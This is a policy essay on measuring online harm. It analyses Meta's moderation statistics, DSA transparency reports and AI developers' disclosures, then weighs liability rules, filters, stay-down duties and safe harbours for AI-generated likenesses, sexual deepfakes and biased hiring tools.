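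Facebook's removals fell quickly. In the first quarter of 2025, it acted on 3.4 million items under its hateful content policy, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Spam removals halved, from 730 million to 366 million. Social Media Today reported that proactive detection had declined by 12% for bullying and 7% for hateful conduct, and later that the decline for bullying had reached 20% by the third quarter.

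User reports did not make up for the drop in automatic removals. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) compares the six months before and after the change. Automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if every extra report led to a removal, the increase would have replaced less than 3% of the lost automatic removals.

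That doesn't mean nearly 18 million harmful posts stayed up, because some of the earlier removals were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, excluding large spam attacks. At that rate, mistakes would account for 3.5 to 7 million of the 35 million removals, so they probably explain only part of the fall. Meta had also relaxed some of its rules, so removals would no longer include posts that it now allows.

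Meta presents the fall in mistakes as the main success. It said it had halved them in the United States by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Engadget noted that Meta hadn't explained how it calculated the first figure. A count of mistakes can also fall because a company removes less content. If a platform makes 1,000 removals, of which 150 are wrong, and then makes 500, of which 75 are wrong, it has halved its mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong.

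Precision avoids this problem, and Meta began to publish it in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If the estimate for December 2024 is comparable, precision has risen from somewhere between 80% and 90%, a smaller gain than the American figures imply. About one removal in 11 on Facebook is still wrong. Meta also says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post, but people post hundreds of billions of items each quarter, so that ceiling would allow hundreds of millions of mistakes.

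How the harm itself changed is less clear. Between the end of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, or about one more view in every 10,000. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March. According to the bullying page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the measure also counts only bullying that a reviewer can recognise without knowing the context. It would miss, for example, a classmate's private joke about a girl's weight.

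Violent and graphic content rose much more.

| Period | Share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they label samples |
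| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta also attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its changes to reduce mistakes, and said that it had taken steps to limit the increase. By the company's account, then, part of the increase came from removing fewer lawful posts. It is impossible to tell how much, because Meta changed its way of measuring during this period. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would help to measure prevalence from the next report onwards, which makes comparisons with 2024 even harder.

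Meta (2022) published an auditor's opinion that its figures for late 2021 were fairly stated under specified criteria, but such an opinion doesn't establish that the criteria measure the right things.

Changes to the rules are the most serious difficulty. The digital-rights group SMEX (2025) argued that Meta's stable figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms, because the changes affected how it assesses violations such as hate speech. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 views on a network are of hateful posts. The network then decides to allow 30% of that material and searches less for the rest, and views of everything the old rules banned rise to 140 per 100,000. Only 98 of those views are of posts the new rules ban, so the official prevalence falls slightly while people see 40% more of what used to count as hate. A regulator could require a company that changes its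 rules to label the same sample under both versions for a year.

### Threats against members of Congress

*Safety Off*, an outside study published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in June 2026, reached a much more alarming result. It analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives, from the six months before and the six months after Meta's change. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, classified the comments, and people checked the findings.

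Most of the counts below come from Ynetnews, but the total for abusive comments comes from Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). The last column accounts for the overall growth in comments.

| | Six months before | Six months after | Change in number | Change in share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times | |
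| Abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | Up 28% |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | Up 66% |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 4.3 times | Up 71% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | None |

Much of the increase in abuse came from the increase in comments, and bullying grew no faster than comments overall. At about the same time, Meta had begun to recommend more political content and a new president had taken office. For a member of Congress who receives four times as many threats, that number matters more than the share of comments that are threats. But the share is better evidence about detection, and it rose substantially for threats and hate, though by far less than fourfold.

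Ynetnews reported that the models were right about 79% of the time. This may mean that about a fifth of the comments they flagged were not abusive. If so, the later total includes around 16,000 mistakes, but the trend would still hold as long as the error rate stayed the same. The figure can hardly mean that the models misjudged a fifth of all comments, because that would be more than 1.6 million errors, and they classed only 102,000 comments as abusive.

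A smaller study has the same weakness. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2025) found a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic harassment of 30 Jewish members of Congress, but the number of comments per day had also risen sharply. The study covered 337,763 comments posted from 1 January to 7 April 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025), so it had very little data from before the change.

Meta replied to CCDH that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", AFP's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. This doesn't contradict the study, because a few thousand threats against 100 politicians are far too few to change an average over billions of views. Meta's figure also depends on its new definition of hateful conduct.

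Meta could have settled much of this by keeping the old detection system for a random 5% of users for six months. Comparing what the two groups saw, judged by the old rules, would have separated the effect of detection from the effects of an election and a new recommendation policy. Nextdoor's trials show that such a test is practical, and a regulator could require one before a large platform reduces detection.

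### User notices in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish figures on their moderation, and since July 2025 they have had to collect these figures in a common format. The first reports in that format cover the second half of 2025 and were due in February 2026. The European Commission promised in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that platforms would be easy to compare. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) tested that promise on the eight largest social networks.

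| Service | Actions on its own initiative | Actions after notices of illegal content | Precision of automated systems | Recall of automated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 155,213 | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 89,275 | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 95,993 | 98% | 94% |
| X | 20.9 million | 388,095 | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (without advertisements, except perhaps for notices) | 30 million | 418,761 | 86% | 0.15% |

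On these figures, Facebook acted on its own initiative about 1,100 times for each time it acted on a notice, and X about 54 times. "Own initiative" can include cases where the platform didn't find the material itself, so these ratios don't show that users' reports hardly matter.

The template defines an action as own-initiative if neither an official order nor a notice of illegal content came before it. As Maynard explains in *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*, a user who reports a post for breaking the platform's bullying rules, rather than the law, hasn't submitted a notice of illegal content, so the removal can count as own-initiative. Others could reply that a platform responding to a complaint isn't acting on its own initiative in any ordinary sense, but the Commission hasn't resolved the question.

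Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts: 700 that its software found, 290 that users reported for breaking its rules, and ten that it received notices about for illegal content. It can report that it made 99% of the removals on its own initiative, because that figure includes removals after user reports, although it found only 70% of the posts itself.

A separate column in the reports counts material that platforms detected solely by automated means. This material accounted for about 87% of own-initiative actions for Facebook, 85% for TikTok and 0.04% for Pornhub. The count better indicates how much software finds, but it leaves out posts that staff discovered without a report.

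Platforms also have to send individual decisions to a public EU database, where they classify similar reports in incompatible ways. TikTok labels almost all its decisions as own-initiative, X labels all its decisions as responses to notifications, and Snapchat attributes 72% to notices of illegal content. Snapchat's database entries include 1.76 million actions after such notices, while its report lists 2,961. A simpler template would have platforms state, for every removal, whether anybody had reported the item by any route before the company found it.

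Accuracy figures can also mislead when few posts break the rules. Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated systems, alongside a recall of 52%. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 posts break the rules. Software that removed nothing would be 99.9% accurate. If it removed 52 of the violations and two harmless posts, its accuracy would be 99.95%, which rounds to 100%, even though it missed nearly half of the violations.

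The recall figures don't necessarily show that X catches more than Facebook, either. Recall depends on how a company finds the violations that its software missed. If it counts only those that users later reported, the platform with 97 finds, three reports and 900 unseen messages has a recall of 97%. If it checked a random sample of everything posted, its figure would be much lower and more accurate. YouTube's near-zero recall is so far from the others that YouTube probably calculates it differently. A regulator who wants to compare platforms has to specify the sample they use to calculate recall.

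Appeals are not a reliable measure of wrongful removals because many people don't contest them, as with copyright notices. When Meta reduced its searches for violating posts in early 2025, appeals and restored posts also fell. Either fewer mistakes or fewer removals could explain the drop.

### What AI developers publish

AI developers publish less, and much of what they publish describes tests rather than actual use. When they release a new model, they commonly report the share of harmful test requests it refused, and sometimes the share of harmless ones it refused by mistake. These figures resemble a filter's recall and error rate, but the developer chooses the requests. A model that refuses 99% of 1,000 harmful test requests may refuse a much smaller share of those from users who keep rewording them.

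The result may also apply to only one version of the product. An audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tests chatbots both through their public websites and through the API that other companies' apps use, because the website can have extra filters. A good score for a developer's own chatbot is therefore weak evidence about an image-editing site that licenses the same model.

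OpenAI has published an estimate that comes closer to measuring prevalence. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time. This estimate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT's answers make things worse. OpenAI also reported that a new model behaved as intended in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. But it chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the two figures can't be combined to give a rate of harm.

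Anthropic publishes counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses. These counts, like a platform's count of removals, can rise because abuse has grown or because the company has become better at catching it.

| Measure | Nearest figure from AI developers | What is generally missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of users who raise a dangerous subject | Share of real outputs that are harmful |
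| Proactive rate | Counts of banned accounts | Whether someone outside had complained first |
| Time to removal | Accounts of single incidents, such as the false tip in Philadelphia | Usual time from a harmful output to its discovery |
| Precision | Harmless test requests refused | Share of real refusals that were right |
| Recall | Harmful test requests refused | Share of real harmful requests stopped |
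| Appeals upheld | Reversed account bans | Outcomes of complaints about refusals, and of complaints from bystanders |

Outsiders can fill few of these gaps. Fontana and colleagues could estimate how often Grok sexualised real people only because it posted its pictures in public, and most chatbot conversations are private. The developer has the records, so a law could require it to draw a random sample of outputs each quarter, remove names and other identifying details, and let an auditor label them under fixed definitions. For outputs that harm bystanders, the sample would be the only measure that doesn't depend on the victim finding out. It would leave out outputs from models people download and run on their own computers.

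## Choosing rules for three AI harms

Legislators usually have to choose a rule before anyone has measured the harm well. They can still choose sensibly by asking five questions in order:

1. Can the affected party see the harm? If not, a rule that waits for reports will miss most cases, so somebody else must search.
2. Can it be undone? If money or removal can repair most of the damage, the law can act afterwards. If not, it has to act beforehand.
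3. Who can stop it at least cost? The duty should normally go to that company.
4. What does a wrong block cost, and to whom? The answer determines how cautious a filter should be and what kind of appeal people need.
5. Can the party responsible pay? If not, the threat of damages won't make it careful, and the law needs a regulator, compulsory insurance or a second company to sue.

Following this order saves work. If victims can't see a harm and nobody can undo it, legislators should decide who must prevent it before they refine the form for reporting it.

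Contracts can shift liability away from the party that should bear it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, says that leading AI developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which can do little to test or fix the model. Its product liability proposals would void such contracts. The legal scholar Guan (2026) also warns that contracts making users cover a provider's losses can weaken the provider's incentive to prevent harm.

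The AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill that would treat AI systems as products, addresses whether developers can pay damages. A deployer could ask to be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Before offering a system in the United States, foreign developers would have to name an agent to receive legal papers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.

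Invented numbers for the reporting chain show how differently a rule that relies on reports would work for three harms.

| Step | Studio's character in a video | Sexual picture of a private person | Biased hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected party finds out | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| Those who find out report it | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| Reports that succeed | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Harm that a successful report averts or repairs | 40% | 25% | 50% |
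| Total harm averted or repaired | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.02% |

### A studio's character in a video generator

An animation studio owns a cartoon otter that people put into AI-generated videos. The studio's software searches public sites and reports the videos it finds, but it can't see those that users keep private. Most of the harm is lost licence income, which a court can order someone to repay. Relying on reports would therefore be tolerable, but the developer can prevent much more of the harm once it has the otter's name and a few reference pictures.

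Suppose users make ten million videos a month, and 100,000 of them show the otter and cost the studio $2 each. Takedown prevents 15.2% of that $200,000 loss, or $30,400. A filter that catches 90% of the otter videos prevents $180,000. If it also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other 9.9 million videos, and each mistake costs a user $1, users lose $49,500. The filter is still about $100,000 a month better than takedown, before counting what it costs to run.

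Given these numbers, the law should set an opt-in default for the otter and require the developer to filter for it, with takedown for videos that get through. The studio can help by supplying reference pictures, but failing to supply them shouldn't count as consent, or the rule would become an opt-out. If fans value otter videos at more than the videos cost the studio, the two companies can agree on a licence, as Disney and OpenAI did for Sora. Ordinary damages should be enough to enforce the rule, since the studio can afford to sue and the developer of a large video generator can usually pay.

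Wrongful blocks harm users, such as someone making a parody. *Decentralizing Content Moderation* (Chang, Segura and Zhang, 2024) compares ways to settle such disputes in a theoretical model. In the model, letting each side answer the other, as in a counter-notice, reduced wrongful removals most. Letting users vote most reduced the harmful material left up, and leaving the decision to the platform cost least. A counter-notice suits the otter dispute because each side knows its own case and neither suffers much from a short delay.

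Takedown alone would be the better choice if the filter wrongly blocked more than about 1.5% of the other videos. A filter can easily recognise a blue otter in a top hat, but may confuse a plain brown one with any other otter.

### A sexual picture of a private person

Reporting can only be a backup for Ruth, because she may never see the fake nude and removing it won't make her colleagues forget it. The table is based on three assumptions: 30% of victims find out, many of those can't face reporting, and most views come before removal even under a 48-hour deadline. If platforms shared information about reported pictures, one report could remove copies on other platforms. That might raise the harm averted by each successful report from 25% to 40%, but the total harm averted would rise only to 4.6%.

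The website that receives the request can prevent far more harm. Suppose its filter stops 80% of attempts, and half of the people it stops give up instead of finding another tool. That would prevent 40% of the pictures. Takedown would then avert 4.6% of the harm from the rest, bringing the total harm averted to about 43%.

The filter might wrongly stop a swimwear shop from editing a photograph or an adult from making a nude of herself. These losses are usually small, and reliable proof of consent from the person pictured could prevent some of them, so the filter should be strict. The platform itself should settle disputes over pictures that are already online. In the error-free version of Chang and colleagues' model, the two sides keep answering each other until one gives up, and the one with more at stake holds out longer, so a determined abuser might outlast Ruth.

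Many nudify sites can't pay damages or are beyond the reach of the courts. The best combination is therefore an opt-in default that requires Ruth's own consent and a prevention duty that a regulator can enforce before any victim complains. The duty should cover both the website and the developer whose model it licenses. Ruth should also have a simple way to get copies removed and a right to fixed minimum damages, so she doesn't have to prove the size of her loss.

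This choice depends on where people make the pictures. If 90% came from models running on people's own computers, the same filter would check only a tenth of attempts and prevent 4% of the pictures. Legislators should then concentrate on the libraries that distribute the models and add-on files, and on removing pictures faster.

### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

The table assumes that a biased tool unfairly rejects 10,000 people, of whom 200 suspect bias, 20 complain and four each recover half of what they lost. The formula leaves out the possibility that one successful lawsuit can also expose the whole pattern, though that may take years. Money can make up for lost wages only if somebody can identify the people who lost them.

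The supplier can find the bias most cheaply because it can compare selection rates across all its customers. Suppose a biased tool would run for three years without testing. If the supplier tests it every quarter, and each test has an independent 80% chance of finding the bias, discovery takes 1.25 quarters on average. If repairs take another quarter, the tool does harm for 2.25 quarters instead of 12, so the tests avert about 81% of the harm.

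Suspending a tool that turns out to be fair is the equivalent of a wrong block. If staff then have to read 2,000 applications at three minutes each, the employer loses 100 hours of work. Missing a real bias harms applicants much more than that loss harms the employer, so a supplier should investigate a suspicious gap before the evidence is conclusive.

An opt-out from automated screening would help few applicants, because they don't know that the tool is biased and may fear that refusing it will count against them. The law should instead require suppliers to search for bias, using auditors that a regulator assigns. New York's audits show how easily employers can avoid a duty that nobody checks. If a search finds a large gap between groups, the supplier should have to prove that the tool measures ability to do the job. Employers should remain liable too, because the supplier may be a start-up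 with no money and because liability gives employers a reason to buy tested software.

Lawmakers should check whether anyone records applicants' ages. If nobody does, the supplier can't compare age groups, and the law should require tests with pairs of invented applications that differ only in age.

### Making each report count for more

Since reporting is hard for victims, the law should get as much as possible out of each report. One way is a stay-down duty, which requires a company to keep reported material from returning. EU copyright law already imposes this duty on large video and music services, but the Take It Down Act doesn't require platforms to block later uploads.

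Platforms can recognise a re-uploaded picture by its digital fingerprint, or hash. Two pictures match if the share of differing digits in their fingerprints is below a threshold (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024, *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*). Suppose each fingerprint has 256 ones and zeros, and the threshold is 12%. A cropped copy that differs from the original in 20 digits (8%) would match it, but a new fake of Ruth that differs in 110 (43%) wouldn't. A higher threshold would catch more edited copies but also more innocent pictures.

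A stay-down duty is harder to apply to an AI generator because every output is new. The developer can train a filter to recognise the otter in any pose. Blocking new fakes of Ruth in the same way would require the developer to store a record of her face and scan everybody's uploads for it. A ban on undressing any real person protects her without that record.

Companies can also share fingerprints, so that one report works on many platforms. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a service for sexual pictures of people under 18, also called Take It Down. The user's device calculates the fingerprint without uploading the picture. Platforms including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok then check uploads for matches. The service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 fingerprints in 2023. Someone facing a threat from an ex-partner can use it before a picture appears online.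 A similar service for adults couldn't help Ruth in advance, because she doesn't have a copy of the fake.

The fingerprints need protection. Hawkes and colleagues used a graphics chip released in 2015 to train an AI model on 1,000 celebrity photographs, and the model turned fingerprints back into rough portraits that showed hair colour and face shape. The researchers recommend cryptographic matching that keeps the fingerprints private. A person should also check the first match on each platform, because otherwise anyone could get a lawful picture blocked by submitting its fingerprint.

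Platforms can also speed up removal by dealing first with reports from organisations that have proved accurate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires this for "trusted flaggers", which national regulators approve. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 reports, including 1,000 from trusted organisations, and can check 1,000 in the first hour. If 95% of the trusted reports and 60% of the rest are valid, the platform finds 950 valid reports in that hour by checking the trusted ones first, compared with about 635 by checking at random. But ordinary victims then wait longer, so reports of intimate pictures should get priority whoever sends them.

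Reports can also matter in court. Under a burden-shifting rule, if a developer has received a credible notice and the same kind of harm happens again, the developer must prove that it took reasonable precautions, so the victim no longer has to discover what the company did. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a related rule, under which a developer would be presumed liable if it departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could rebut this presumption by showing that it had followed the standards or, if none existed, had maintained reasonable safeguards.

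A notice already helped two publishers in Munich after Google's AI search summaries falsely linked them to scams. Techdirt reports that they wrote to Google, which didn't respond adequately, and a court temporarily barred it from repeating the claims. The publishers could act because they had seen the summaries. Shifting the burden helps people much less if they never learn of the harm, although other people's notices can help them by making the developer fix the fault.

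Some people might send thousands of notices just to strengthen a future lawsuit. A notice should therefore have to include evidence of a particular output, and knowingly false notices should carry a penalty. Deployers should also have to pass notices on to the developer, so that the developer can't avoid the burden by staying uninformed.

### Safe harbours for AI developers

A legislature can also offer protection from lawsuits to developers who take precautions. This protection becomes more valuable as liability grows, and the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

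Haykel describes a version of this bargain in California's SB 813, as it stood in 2025. Two other examples are the U.S. Senate's RISE Act (*S. 2081*, 2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would license private organisations to verify AI systems. Citizen Portal's account of a hearing describes a draft provision that would help verified developers in court. Lin and Guan (2025) propose a scheme for copyright in *From Safe Harbours to AI Harbours*.

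| Proposal | What the company must do | What it gets | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, 2025 version | Pass an audit by a private body that the state has approved | A defence against claims for injury or property damage | Bodies that need clients may compete by being lenient |
| RISE Act | Publish and update documents on how the product works and fails | Immunity for errors when a licensed professional uses it for a client | Disclosure standards are immature, and clients depend on what the professional understands |
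| SB 3444 | Publish a safety plan and test results, and follow the plan | Immunity for disasters it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly | Careless developers keep their immunity |
| Ohio HB 628 | Pass verification by a licensed organisation | A presumption in its favour, which the victim can try to rebut | The victim has to prove more, with less information |
| Lin and Guan's "AI harbour" | Disclose data sources, limit memorised copies or filter outputs, depending on its role | Immunity from copyright claims | AI companies help to make the output, while hosts only store it |

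Any bargain based on audits depends on good tests, and reliable tests are still very hard to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Haykel adds that an audit may be out of date within months and that a state attorney general may lack the expertise to notice.

A legislature can require audits without granting immunity. Illinois did so in SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, went back to a committee in May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). California's governor signed SB 813 in September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes the law's criteria for choosing verifiers but mentions no defence for the companies they verify.

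Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed SB 3444, but Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill's text supports Anthropic's objection, because it gives developers immunity for certain disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do $1 billion in damage. A careless developer could therefore be liable if someone used its model to kill 99 people with a chemical weapon, but not if they killed 100. The Future of Life Institute proposes the reverse, strict liability for catastrophes, because victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. Strict liability would need compulsory insurance, since a large enough disaster could bankrupt any developer.

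The RISE Act has a smaller gap because it gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after discovering a serious new fault. If the fault injures a doctor's patient on day ten, the patient generally can't sue the developer unless it was reckless.

Shamov (2025), in *Rethinking Online Intermediary Liability in the Age of Generative AI*, objects to giving AI companies a host's safe harbour because they choose the training data, design the model and run the system that produces the output. Shamov would impose duties similar to Lin and Guan's, but treat compliance as a defence or a reason to reduce liability. A court could then make a compliant developer pay for some of the remaining harm, whereas full immunity would leave the victim with the whole loss. Developers also gain less from an American safe harbour since *Cox* narrowed their liability for users' infringement.

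Haykel suggests two narrower protections. One is a cap on damages, though the developer would pay nothing for harm beyond the cap. The other is immunity only from suits by customers who chose to use the product, which leaves bystanders free to sue. This second option is much better for Ruth, who never agreed to anything. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a draft House bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties like her to sue developers.

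All of these bargains tend to favour large companies, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose certification costs $2 million a year and removes expected liability of 50 cents per user. It would save a developer with 100 million users $50 million in liability, but one with 50,000 users only $25,000, so the smaller developer would not certify and would remain liable. Certification saves money only above four million users, and the large developer has a cost advantage of 48 cents per user even if its product is no safer. SB 3444 would exclude small developers, since it covers only those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations or $100 million of computing.

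Different rules in each state would add to fixed costs. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws partly because they could add to these differences between states, while OpenAI supported the laws.

Basing certification fees on size would reduce the advantage. At ten cents per user, the large developer would pay $10 million and the small one $5,000. Both would still save money by joining, and the fees would more than cover two audits at $2 million each. Small deployers that license a model could also rely on its developer's certificate for the parts of the system that the developer controls.
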